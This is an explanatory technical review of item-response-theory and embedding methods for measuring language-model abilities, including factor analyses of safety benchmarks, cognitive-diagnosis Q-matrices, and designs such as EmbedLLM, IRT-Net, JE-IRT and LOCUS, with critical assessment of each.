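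"General reasoning" is too narrow a name for a dimension that correlates so strongly with WMDP and MMLU-Pro, since both depend heavily on what a model knows. "Safety" is too broad a name for the other dimension, which would be better described as "refusal of harmful requests". All six benchmarks that correlate with it above 0.8 mainly test whether a model refuses such requests, while a test of stereotypes and a test of dangerous knowledge barely correlate with it.

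These results are weak evidence against a general ability, because all six reasoning benchmarks follow a single dimension and the second dimension reflects a model's willingness to do things more than its ability to do them. A second number is still useful, and two are enough for BenchMIRT to predict held-out answers better than a benchmark's average does. But Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and none of its 100 models came out after March 2025.

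### Three kinds of safety

The safety dimension may itself have parts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions, partly in order to build much shorter tests. They counted an answer as correct if it was what the benchmark's designers wanted, which could mean refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth. They then worked in two stages:

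1. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, so that each model had eight abilities, one per benchmark.
2. They ran a factor analysis on the correlations between these eight abilities, using the 134 models with a valid score on every question. They allowed the factors to correlate.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors to describe their results, but they consider only "at least two" to be firmly established.

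| Factor | Benchmarks | What marked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness is the trade-off between too little caution and too much. A model passes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and passes OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on the first two correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. A negative loading usually points to a faulty item in an ordinary test, but OR-Bench-Hard's negative loading reflects the trade-off. Averaging the three scores would cancel out much of what they have in common, and if harmful requests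 dominated the average, a developer could raise it by making a model refuse more of everything.

A single dimension, with caution at one end and helpfulness at the other, can represent this trade-off. The argument for a second dimension is instead that truthfulness correlates at only 0.01 with refusal strictness.

### Why not fit MIRT directly?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer two stages to fitting one multidimensional formula to all the answers at once, for practical reasons. They say that an ability that belongs to one benchmark is easy to interpret and that the two-stage estimates are stable, whereas an unrestricted MIRT with several dimensions has up to about 25,000 parameters to estimate from only 134 models.

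They also argue that the two-stage method estimates the same thing as a restricted MIRT with eight abilities, one per benchmark, which may correlate freely, and with each item loading only on its own benchmark's ability. The answers within a benchmark then follow an ordinary 2PL, so fitting each benchmark separately loses no information about the items. The factor analysis is needed only to explain the correlations between the eight abilities. With 200 to 1,318 items per benchmark, the ability estimates contain little error, and any error pulls the correlations towards zero, so the method would understate what the benchmarks share.

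This argument assumes that no item depends on more than one ability. If some questions in a harm benchmark also required truthfulness, the ability fitted to that benchmark would blend the two, and the factor analysis couldn't separate them. Ai2's results suggest that such blends exist, since the harmful and harmless prompts in WildJailbreak are associated with different dimensions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the assumption by fitting an unrestricted MIRT. When they averaged the loadings over each benchmark, they again found refusal strictness, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This supports the pattern between benchmarks, but it is a weak test of the assumption because averaging would hide individual items that depend on two abilities.

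The evidence for the factors' names is weaker than the evidence for their number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the names by looking at which benchmarks load together, and they warn that the names are summaries and may not be validated constructs. Two of the three factors rest on only two benchmarks each, and the benchmarks don't match the names very well. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests that aren't especially contextual, and Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, not truthfulness.

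The factors also match how the answers were marked, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Language models judged the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, while AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks marked by a program that searches for set phrases. If some models refuse in unusual words, the program will misjudge them on both benchmarks, which could create a correlation that has nothing to do with harm in context. Marking AdvBench again with a language model would be a simple test. The evidence for refusal strictness is stronger, because the negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard is what we would expect if models differ in caution.

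### Eight skills from 44 tasks

Safety tests can't show whether ability itself divides into parts. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked for such parts in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, most of them tests of language understanding, question answering and summarising. They averaged the results over three prompts per task. Their factor analysis used only the variance that tasks share, and they kept eight factors, enough to explain more than 85% of the variance.

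To name each factor, Maimon and colleagues asked language models what skill the tasks with the strongest loadings had in common, then refined the suggestions themselves. The eight skills are general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialised knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

Only some of the names fit well. Several tasks in which a model answers questions about a text or summarises it load above 0.8 on long-document comprehension. The name "social and ethical judgement" fits poorly. The strongest loading on that factor is 0.38, from a test of recognising toxic comments, so the factor explains only 14% of the variance even in its best task. The next strongest positive loading is from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that loads mainly on entailment and bias (0.64). "Specialised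 knowledge" is also a poor fit, because the task with the highest loading on it (0.84) is BoolQ, which consists of everyday yes-or-no questions about short passages.

The models' scores also raise doubts. Pythia-Chat-7B, a small early chatbot, is one of the two highest scorers on graduate-level reasoning, ahead of much larger and newer models. Maimon and colleagues credit its training on scientific papers. A simpler explanation is that they kept the factors uncorrelated, so the score reflects how well a model does on graduate-level questions given its other seven skills. A weak model can score well on such a measure if it is slightly less weak there than elsewhere. On instruction following, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. That one score accounts for about 45% of the variance among the 60 models (5.2² / 60), so the factor may largely describe a single model.

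Eight uncorrelated factors don't rule out a general ability either. Maimon and colleagues rotated the axes with varimax, a method designed to find factors that each load strongly on a few tasks and weakly on the rest. A general ability would load on nearly every task, so varimax tends to spread it across the other factors.

Maimon and colleagues report that their solution is stable. When they left out 30% of the models at random, every factor came back within 14 degrees of its original direction. But when they asked for six or seven factors instead of eight, the result differed from the original by 43 to 60 degrees, so the skills depend on the number of factors chosen. A stable factor could also reflect a method of testing rather than a skill. Maimon and colleagues note that tasks tend to group by the form of the answer, with classification tasks on some factors and written answers on others.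 They scored most classification tasks against fixed answers and had a language model judge the written ones, so here too the marking may have shaped the factors.

Maimon and colleagues also compared the skills with an outside measure, Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. A plain average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86. They attribute this to a few tasks that resemble what Arena users ask for. They may be right, but the comparison still gives no reason to prefer the eight skills to a plain average.

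### An experiment on planning

Huang and colleagues' comparison of formulas favoured two planning abilities. Going from two abilities to four raised the accuracy of their non-compensatory formula only from 86.1% to 86.3%. They also did more to test the names they gave their dimensions.

They named the two abilities only after examining how each responds to changes in the models and the questions. *Operational reasoning* is working out what happens at a single step, such as which actions are possible now, what an action will change, or where a plan first goes wrong. *Structural enumeration* is surveying everything that could happen, for example to decide whether a fact can ever become true, or what must be true at some point in every successful plan.

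In their estimates, operational reasoning rises steeply with model size and improves when models reason before answering, while structural enumeration does neither. Larger models may still be better at structural questions. When it could reason, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters correctly answered 56.9% of questions about whether a fact can become true, about twice the average of 29%. The formula multiplies the two abilities on every question, so such a gain can show up as better operational reasoning. Some structural questions are also so hard that almost every model fails them, so they give little information about which models are better.

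Huang and colleagues then compared free-form answers with yes-or-no versions of the questions. Across six types of question, the yes-or-no version raised accuracy most on the types that demand the most structural enumeration, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They take this as support for the name, because a model that only has to check a suggested answer doesn't need to search for one. But guessing would have the same effect, because it gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and so raises accuracy most on the types that models otherwise fail most often. If every model had guessed on the yes-or-no versions, the reported free-form accuracies would still give a rank correlation of 0.94.

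Their experiment is more convincing. They used planning software to work out every fact that could become true in a problem, and put the list into the Qwen model's prompt. If the model's weakness was enumeration, the list should help with structural questions but not with operational ones.

- On questions about whether a fact can become true, accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a list with errors that pointed to the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points.
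- On operational questions, a correct list had no clear effect.
- When Huang and colleagues added the assisted model to the analysis as a new test-taker, its estimated structural enumeration was higher, while its operational reasoning hadn't clearly changed.

A smaller Gemma model gained just as much. This is the only study of the four that changed what a model had to do and checked whether the expected dimension moved. But the gain came from only one of the three types of structural question. On the other two, accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3% for questions about what every plan must pass through, and from 6.9% to 10.0% for questions about actions that can never become possible. The results support a narrower name, perhaps "listing reachable facts", better than the general name "structural enumeration".

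### Choosing the names first

In the confirmatory approach, the analyst lists the abilities in a Q-matrix before fitting a model, so the dimensions don't have to be named afterwards. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) trace the Q-matrix to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*.

Educational testers often combine a Q-matrix with a *cognitive diagnosis model*, in which abilities are not matters of degree. Each test-taker has either mastered an ability or not, so the ability vector is a list of ones and zeros called a mastery profile. Liu and colleagues use a version named DINA. Write α_k = 1 if a language model has mastered ability k, and q_k = 1 if the item requires it. Then

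η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

P(correct) = c if η = 1, and g if η = 0

An ability that the item doesn't require contributes a factor of 1, since any number to the power 0 counts as 1 here. So η is 1 only if the model has mastered every ability the item requires. Setting c below 1 allows for slips, and setting g above 0 allows for lucky guesses. Suppose a question about calculating legal damages requires both maths and law, with c = 0.8 and g = 0.2. A model that has mastered both has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly, while a model that has mastered only maths has a 0.2 chance, the same as one that has mastered neither. In DINA, as in the non-compensatory formula, strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another.

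Such profiles are easy to read but hard to estimate when there are many abilities. The standard method sums the likelihood over every possible profile. Five abilities allow 32 profiles, 20 allow about a million, and 28 allow 268 million. Writing the Q-matrix by hand also becomes impractical, because experts would have to judge thousands of questions against dozens of abilities.

Liu and colleagues avoid the sum by updating one entry of one profile at a time, and they use the text of the questions to draft the Q-matrix. They applied the method to 903 competition problems from MATH and the answers of 2,765 language models:

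1. An embedding model turns each problem and its worked solution into a vector, so that problems with similar content lie close together.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the problems into 28 groups of at least ten, keeping to the seven subject areas that MATH already uses.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, describes the skill that each group has in common. Liu and colleagues compare its description with the group's typical keywords and settle on a name.
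4. The draft Q-matrix has a single 1 for each problem, under its own group's skill.
5. The fit starts from a 90% probability that each entry of the draft is right, and the models' answers then revise it.

One problem is to find when two quadratic equations share a root. The draft put it under complex numbers, probably because the solution includes the step r³ = 1. After fitting, the required abilities were "solve equations" and "range of functions" instead. "Solve equations" is clearly a better description, though "range of functions" is a less obvious part of the solution.

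With so many models, even weak evidence from each model's answers can overturn the draft. A probability of 90% in the draft equals about 2.2 units of log-likelihood, or 0.0008 per model. The text therefore matters most when the answers contain little information. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data, in which they knew the true Q-matrix. With 15 abilities, the weight they gave to the draft made little difference. With 30 abilities, 1,000 items, 500 test-takers and fairly noisy answers, giving it more weight raised the share of items with exactly the right abilities from 86% to 97%. With 3,000 test-takers, the share was almost 100% whatever the weight. However, these drafts were about 95% correct by design, and nobody knows how accurate a draft based on real text would be.

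The mastery profiles for real models are less clear-cut than the formula implies. On average, a model that has mastered everything a problem requires still answers correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 15% for one that lacks something. A model's average mastery has a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy, so the profiles mostly reflect how good the model is overall. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that the method finds the true profiles given enough data, but the theorem requires every possible profile to occur among the test-takers, which is impossible with 268 million possible profiles and 2,765 models.

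The skills' names also come from the draft. If many problems are then reassigned to different skills based on the answers, a skill's name may no longer describe the problems that determine who has mastered it. Liu and colleagues support the names by explaining the changes for 45 of the problems, which shows that many of the assignments are plausible. They don't test whether mastery of a named skill predicts anything beyond the problems used to estimate it.

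*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the names and the Q-matrix fixed. A language model lists the abilities that each maths question requires and arranges them in a hierarchy, which experts review in full. The language model then links each question to abilities from a final list of 35, and experts check a 10% sample. Some of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as geometry, and others are ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. Each ability is a number from 0 to 1, and a small neural network combines them to predict the chance of success. The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance.

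Zhang and colleagues first compared each ability with accuracy on the questions linked to it, for 41 models on three maths benchmarks. Eighteen of the 35 abilities had a rank correlation above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the abilities match their names, because the ability estimates came from the same questions. They then estimated the abilities separately on each benchmark, so that each set of estimates came from different questions, and compared the results for the 19 abilities that had more than ten questions on all three. Fourteen of these had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks.

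Models that do well at geometry on one benchmark tend to do well at geometry on another, but a single general ability would produce that result too. To justify calling the ability "geometry", geometry scores on one benchmark would have to correlate more strongly with geometry scores on another than with algebra scores. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The difference between the two correlations might be small, as it was when Epoch AI compared correlations between whole benchmarks in the same category with those between benchmarks in different categories.

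## The view that ability depends on the question: learned embeddings

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) point out in *JE-IRT* that language models learn from text on many subjects at once, so their strengths need not follow the categories people use to sort questions. Schools teach geometry and algebra as separate subjects, for example, but a model's training doesn't separate them. A model trained on a lot of medical text might be best at questions about drugs, slightly worse at questions about nutrition, and no better than other models at questions about tax. If ability changes gradually with content like this, a short list of named abilities will describe it poorly.

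Researchers who hold this view place models and questions in a shared space of tens or hundreds of dimensions. An encoder, a program that converts text into numbers, turns each question into a vector called the question embedding. Each language model also gets a vector, and the chance of a correct answer depends on how the two vectors relate. The formulas are similar to those of MIRT, but each question's vector comes from its text, so researchers can predict how a model will do on a question that no model has answered.

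The main practical reason to want such a space is routing, which means choosing for each question the model most likely to answer it correctly. With only one ability value per model, a router would always choose the same model. *MIRT* (2026), a paper on routing among several agents, proves a result of this kind. *IRT-Router* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already used a multidimensional formula to choose between language models.

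This view holds that the content of a question predicts which models will do well on it, and that similar questions suit similar models. These claims distinguish it from describing models by a few named abilities, which would also let different models lead on different questions. The main designs built on this idea all use the same dataset.

### The EmbedLLM dataset

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbedLLM*, collected the answers of 112 open-weight models to 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks, giving a correctness matrix of about four million cells. They used a standard open-source program to ask the questions and mark the answers. The models range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and some specialise in code, mathematics, medicine or physics. Many are variations on the same few base models. The newest belong to the Llama 3 family from April 2024, so the matrix includes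 no models comparable to today's leading ones.

The average accuracies in the table come from *Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The question counts are the sizes of the benchmarks' usual evaluation sets, except for GPQA, which accounts for the remaining 5,960 questions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Average accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
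|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 14,042 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 5,960 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| MedMCQA | medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| MathQA | mathematical word problems | 2,985 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| ASDiv | primary-school word problems | 2,305 | 0.04 | near 0 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 1,954 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 1,838 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
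| GSM8K | school maths in several steps | 1,319 | 0.42 | near 0 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 817 | 0.36 | varies |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 651 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

GPQA has only 546 distinct questions, so the dataset's 5,960 GPQA entries must repeat most of them many times. GPQA comes in three overlapping sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, and 5,960 is exactly five times their total. Zhuang and colleagues therefore probably included each set in five prompt formats, so each question would occur five to fifteen times.

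Chen and colleagues divided the questions at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Nearly every GPQA question in the test portion would then have another version in the training portion, so those questions aren't really unseen. They merged questions that occurred more than once, but this removed only 381, presumably because the versions differ in wording or in the order of the options.

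ASDiv looks faulty too. Its problems are generally easier than those in GSM8K, yet the same models average 0.04 on ASDiv and 0.42 on GSM8K. The program probably marked many correct answers as wrong. The average on SocialIQA is about what guessing would give. Chen and colleagues left these two benchmarks out of one of their experiments because the nearly uniform scores might be noise.

GPQA, ASDiv and SocialIQA together make up 28% of the questions, and models' answers to them carry little information about ability. These questions can still make a method look accurate, because anyone who recognises an ASDiv problem can predict that every model will fail it and be right 96% of the time.

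### EmbedLLM: one regression per model

EmbedLLM is also the name of the method that Zhuang and colleagues introduced with the dataset. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns the text of the question into a list of 768 numbers, x. The encoder is a small language model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. It is frozen, meaning that EmbedLLM uses it as it is and never adjusts it.
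2. A projection layer turns x into a list of d numbers, q = Wx + c, where W is a table of weights and c a list of constants.
3. EmbedLLM multiplies each number in q by the matching number in the language model's vector v, which gives the products v₁q₁, v₂q₂ and so on.
4. A linear classifier combines the products into two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Applying σ to their difference gives the predicted chance of a correct answer.

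Training adjusts W, c, the classifier and all 112 vectors together to minimise the binary cross-entropy. The only information EmbedLLM receives about each language model is one row of ones and zeros. It has no access to the model's size, its training data or the wording of its answers.

These four steps amount to something quite familiar. Let u₁, u₂, … be the differences between the classifier's weights for "correct" and "incorrect", and let b be the difference between its two constants. Then

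log-odds = u₁v₁q₁ + u₂v₂q₂ + … + b

If θ stands for the list (u₁v₁, u₂v₂, …), this becomes

log-odds = θ·(Wx + c) + b = (Wᵀθ)·x + (θ·c + b)

The last expression is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the text embedding, plus a constant. So each language model has its own logistic regression that predicts from a question's text whether the model will answer correctly. Its coefficients are Wᵀθ and its intercept is θ·c + b.

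The middle expression is MIRT, with ability vector θ and loadings Wx + c. In ordinary MIRT, each item also has its own intercept, but here the intercept b is the same for all questions. EmbedLLM can still make some questions harder than others. If every model has the value 1 on some dimension, a low loading on that dimension lowers every model's chance of answering correctly, just as a low intercept would.

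The shared table W links the regressions. If d were 2, every language model's coefficients would be a mixture of the same two patterns of 768 numbers, and the model's vector would give the proportions. For instance, one pattern might pick out questions about calculation, and the other might pick out questions about medicine. EmbedLLM could then learn the patterns from all 112 models' answers, and would need only two numbers to describe each model.

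But the link between the models' coefficients weakens as d grows. There are only 112 lists of coefficients, so once d reaches 112, a suitable W and c can produce any set of lists and intercepts. Yao and colleagues give the length of EmbedLLM's vectors as 252. At that length, the formula can express everything that 112 separate regressions can, and it has about 222,000 parameters, compared with about 86,000 for the regressions. The formula doesn't require training to find patterns common to the models, though training may still find them before it fits each model's peculiarities.

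### Difficulty that the text doesn't show

A regression on the text embedding can't use anything that the embedding leaves out. For example, "Is 7,917 a prime number?" can be answered by adding up the digits, which come to 24, so the number is divisible by 3. Answering "Is 7,919 a prime number?" requires ruling out every prime up to 83 as a divisor. A sentence encoder would probably give the two questions almost the same embedding, since they are about the same thing, and EmbedLLM would then predict almost the same chance of a correct answer to both. MIRT fitted directly to the answers could give them different intercepts, but EmbedLLM can't, even when both questions are in its training data.

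Some information that *is* in the embedding also goes unused, because the log-odds must be a weighted sum. Suppose a language model does well on short medical and long legal questions, but badly on long medical and short legal ones. No weighted sum of length and subject can produce that pattern. The designs that followed EmbedLLM remove this second limitation, at least in principle. Information missing from the embedding is still a limitation for new questions, where only the text is available.

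### IRT-Net: a separate number for difficulty

Chen and colleagues objected that EmbedLLM doesn't state how difficult a question is or which abilities it draws on. Their own design, IRT-Net, uses a formula from item response theory:

P(correct) = σ(α·θ − β)

The language model has an ability vector θ of 232 numbers. The question has a discrimination vector α of the same length, which corresponds to the loadings in MIRT, and a single difficulty value β. IRT-Net computes α and β from the question's text.

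IRT-Net starts with the same frozen sentence encoder as EmbedLLM. The text embedding then enters a *mixture of experts*, a layer that combines the outputs of many small networks. IRT-Net has 40 of these experts, four times the number of benchmarks, and one more that contributes equally to every question. Another network, the gate, uses the embedding to compute a weight for each of the 40. Two linear layers turn the combined output into α and β.

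IRT-Net differs from EmbedLLM because its gate varies the weights with the question. Medical and legal questions can go mainly to different experts that treat length in opposite ways, so IRT-Net can represent the pattern that a weighted sum cannot. An ordinary neural network could also represent it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the experts with an ordinary network of the same size, accuracy in predicting answers fell by only 0.9 points.

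Giving difficulty its own number makes the formula easier to read, but it adds less than it seems to. EmbedLLM can already represent any difficulty that is linear in the text embedding, through a dimension on which all models have the same value. And IRT-Net's formula doesn't determine β. If we add some vector t to the θ of every language model and add α·t to the β of every question, all the predictions stay the same:

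α·(θ + t) − (β + α·t) = α·θ − β

The 2PL usually fixes the average ability at zero, but IRT-Net doesn't, so training can split a question's difficulty between β and the language models' vectors.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. On GPQA, where average accuracy is 0.21, the log-odds of a wrong answer are log(0.79 / 0.21) ≈ 1.32, but the average β is only 0.71. On PIQA the corresponding figures are −1.27 and −0.78. Across the ten benchmarks, the average β is between about half and two thirds of the log-odds. The rest has to come from α·θ, and so from something the models' vectors have in common. β still orders the benchmarks well by difficulty, since a benchmark's average β has a correlation of −0.97 with its average accuracy.

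### JE-IRT: direction for content, length for difficulty

In IRT-Net, α can have any length, and a longer α magnifies the differences between language models. Two questions can therefore call on exactly the same mixture of abilities and still separate the models to very different degrees. Yao and colleagues wanted a space in which angles and distances mean the same thing for every question. Their design, JE-IRT, appeared within weeks of IRT-Net and doesn't build on it, but it removes this freedom. Each question has one vector, E_Q, each language model has one vector, E_M, and

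P(correct) = σ(E_Q·E_M / ‖E_Q‖ − ‖E_Q‖)

where ‖E_Q‖ is the length of the question's vector. The first term measures how far the language model's vector reaches in the direction of the question's vector. Yao and colleagues define this as the model's ability *on that question*. The formula then subtracts the length of the question's vector. Direction is meant to stand for what the question is about, and length for how difficult it is.

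In the MIRT example, language model A has the vector (2, 0) and B has (0.5, 1.5), where the first dimension is maths and the second is law. Question 1 is an easy maths question with the vector (0.5, 0). Question 2 mixes law and maths and has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Question 3 has the same mixture but is harder, with the vector (1.2, 1.6). For B on question 2, the product E_Q·E_M is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.5 and the length of E_Q is 1, so the log-odds are 1.5 / 1 − 1 = 0.5 and the chance of a correct answer is 0.62.

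| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ability of A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ability of B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance for A | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Chance for B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The vectors for questions 2 and 3 point in the same direction, so each language model has the same ability on both, and only the length of a question's vector lowers the model's chance of answering correctly.

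Dividing by ‖E_Q‖ gives every question a loading vector of length 1. As Yao and colleagues show, the formula is then MIRT with loadings E_Q/‖E_Q‖ and difficulty ‖E_Q‖. It is therefore a multidimensional relative of the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally. A badly written question, on which strong and weak models do about equally well, would need a small loading vector, which JE-IRT doesn't allow. With many dimensions, the question's vector can instead point in a direction along which the language models hardly differ.

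The question vectors come from a frozen encoder followed by an adapter, a trainable two-layer network. Yao and colleagues tried the encoder that EmbedLLM uses and a larger one, ModernBERT-Large. They argue that a wide enough adapter can give the training questions almost any directions and lengths, as long as their text embeddings differ. JE-IRT could therefore learn that 7,919 is a harder number than 7,917 if it were trained on the answers for both, but it would have memorised those two cases, which wouldn't help with the next number.

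### Two propositions about JE-IRT

Yao and colleagues prove that their formula does not impose a single ranking of language models by ability. One model can have higher ability than another on one question and lower ability on a different question. To show this, they choose two questions whose vectors point in different directions and give each of two models a vector of length 1 along a different one of these directions. Each model then has an ability of 1 on the question that matches its direction. On the other question, its ability is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is less than 1.

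In the table, A leads on question 1 and B leads on question 2. MIRT and EmbedLLM also allow such reversals, so allowing them distinguishes JE-IRT only from formulas with a single ability per model. Yao and colleagues report that in the EmbedLLM dataset, stronger models often miss questions that weaker ones answer correctly.

The other proposition is that similar questions get similar predictions. If the cosine of the angle between two question vectors is 1 − ε, then the chances P₁ and P₂ that a language model will answer them correctly satisfy

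|P₁ − P₂| ≤ ¼ ( √(2ε) ‖E_M‖ + | ‖E_Q₁‖ − ‖E_Q₂‖ | )

The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of σ, √(2ε) is the distance between the two questions' unit direction vectors, and the last term is the difference in difficulty. Suppose two equally long question vectors are about 11.5 degrees apart, so that ε = 0.02. For model A, whose vector has length 2, the predicted chances can differ by at most ¼ × 0.2 × 2 = 0.10. For a language model with a vector five times as long, the limit would be 0.50, which is too loose to guarantee much.

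This proposition concerns similarity between the vectors that the adapter produces. It doesn't ensure that similarly worded questions get similar vectors, or that a real language model does equally well on questions with similar vectors. EmbedLLM has a comparable limit, since its log-odds for two questions can differ by at most the length of its coefficient vector times the distance between the text embeddings. These designs therefore assume smoothness. Evidence for that assumption has to come from predictions on new questions, and it is modest so far. In a comparison by Yao and colleagues, EmbedLLM predicted 74.1% of held-out answers correctly, while a rule that used only the question's benchmark reached 71.1%. JE-IRT did slightly better than EmbedLLM.

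### Does length measure difficulty?

Difficulty in JE-IRT has the same ambiguity as β in IRT-Net, because fixing the length of the loadings doesn't fix the zero point of the space. In the worked example, we can add (2, 0) to the vectors of both language models, which makes A (4, 0) and B (2.5, 1.5). If we also stretch the three question vectors to lengths of 2.5, 2.2 and 3.2 without changing their directions, all six chances stay the same. But question 1's vector, which was shorter than question 2's, is now longer, so we can't tell from the answers alone which of the two questions is more difficult in JE-IRT's sense.

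Questions 2 and 3 still differ in length by 1, because they point in the same direction. Length is therefore a sound measure of difficulty among questions that draw on the same mixture of abilities, but comparisons between different mixtures depend on where the zero point happens to end up after training. In practice, Yao and colleagues find that the language models' average accuracy falls almost steadily as question vectors get longer, so the zero point seems to end up in a reasonable place.

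If two questions point in exactly opposite directions, the formula makes a language model's ability on one the negative of its ability on the other. The model's two log-odds add up to the negative of the sum of the lengths, so it can't have a better than even chance on both questions. Yao and colleagues looked for such a pair and found one in SocialIQA, where most models answered one question correctly and got the other wrong. They suggest that the questions may involve a trade-off between abilities.

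A tendency to choose answers in one position is at least as likely an explanation. If the correct options were in different positions, this tendency would produce the same pattern, and JE-IRT would represent it as a direction in ability space. Both questions describe something a person did and then ask how the reader would describe that person, so it is hard to see what opposite abilities they could require. The models' average score on SocialIQA is also about what guessing would give.

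### LOCUS: computing the vector from the answers

In EmbedLLM, IRT-Net and JE-IRT, training directly adjusts the numbers in each language model's vector until the predictions fit the data. Patel, Cocke and Joshi (2026), in *LOCUS*, object that every new language model requires another round of fitting, and that the same answers can lead to different vectors, which makes the distances between vectors unreliable.

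They used EmbedLLM to demonstrate the second problem. After training it, they froze everything except the language models' vectors and fitted those again to the same answers. The new vectors were far from the old ones, but at most 8.1% of the predictions for test questions changed. Much of the movement must therefore have been in directions that hardly affect EmbedLLM's predictions.

The derivation above makes this instability less surprising. With the rest of EmbedLLM frozen, fitting one vector is a logistic regression on the d numbers in q. If some combination of those numbers barely varies from question to question, the matching combination of the vector's entries has almost no effect on the loss, and training may leave it near its random starting value. A normal prior like the one in MIRT would pull such combinations to zero and give each language model a single best vector. The instability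 is therefore at least as good a reason to add a prior as to stop fitting the vectors.

Patel and colleagues stopped fitting them. LOCUS trains an encoder that takes in a language model's marked answers and puts out its vector:

1. A frozen sentence encoder, the same one as in EmbedLLM, turns each question into 768 numbers.
2. A small network combines these with the mark, 1 or 0, into a *token* of 128 numbers. One token might represent a question about kidney function that the language model got right.
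3. Two blocks of attention layers let the tokens exchange information. Attention is the operation that transformers, the networks behind most language models, use to combine words. Each output is a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that depend on their content.
4. A last attention layer pools all the tokens into one vector of 128 numbers, which becomes the language model's ability vector.
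5. To predict a new answer, another small network takes this vector and the text embedding of the new question and puts out the log-odds of success.

With 4,096 answers, having every token attend to every other would take about 16.8 million comparisons in each layer. LOCUS instead sends the information through 64 intermediate vectors. These first attend to all the tokens, and then the tokens attend to them, which takes about 262,000 comparisons in each direction. The layers ignore the order of the tokens, so shuffling the questions doesn't change the result.

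LOCUS trains the encoder and the predictor together. At each training step, it takes a batch of language models and draws two random samples of each model's answers. The encoder compresses one sample into a vector, and the predictor uses that vector to predict the other. The samples may overlap, but the encoder still has to learn to keep information that helps predict answers it hasn't been given.

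After training, LOCUS can add a new language model with one pass through the encoder, leaving the other models' vectors unchanged. The models don't all have to answer the same questions. Two language models with identical answers to the same questions get identical vectors, which wasn't true when Patel and colleagues refitted EmbedLLM. But this holds only within one trained encoder. Training LOCUS again from a different random start would probably produce a different space, and vectors from the two spaces wouldn't be comparable.

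LOCUS also drops the readable formula that IRT-Net and JE-IRT introduced. Its predictor is a neural network with 64 hidden units and has no loadings or difficulty. Increasing one number in a language model's vector may raise its predicted chance of answering one question correctly and lower it for another, and we can find out only by running the predictor. In JE-IRT, we can at least measure how far a language model's vector extends in the direction of a question.

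One of Patel and colleagues' experiments bears on whether these vectors record ability that varies with content. For each language model, they made up a set of answers that matched its accuracy on each type of task, but chose at random which questions counted as correct. They then encoded these answers and looked for the real vectors closest to the result. With 8,192 answers, the imitated model's real vector was among the ten nearest in almost 97% of cases, compared with about 9% if the ten had been picked at random from the 112 real vectors.

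Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that LOCUS captures performance on whole tasks and doesn't merely memorise individual questions. But the encoder placed the invented answers near the right vector even though they contained no information about which questions within a task the model could answer correctly. A handful of accuracies, one per task, was enough to find a language model's approximate position in a 128-dimensional space.

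## The view that the vectors describe the tests and the pool of models

Sceptics argue that an ability vector describes the table of answers it was fitted to more than it describes the model. A dimension appears in the fit only if some of the questions test it and the models in the pool differ in it, so the choice of questions and models strongly affects which dimensions appear.

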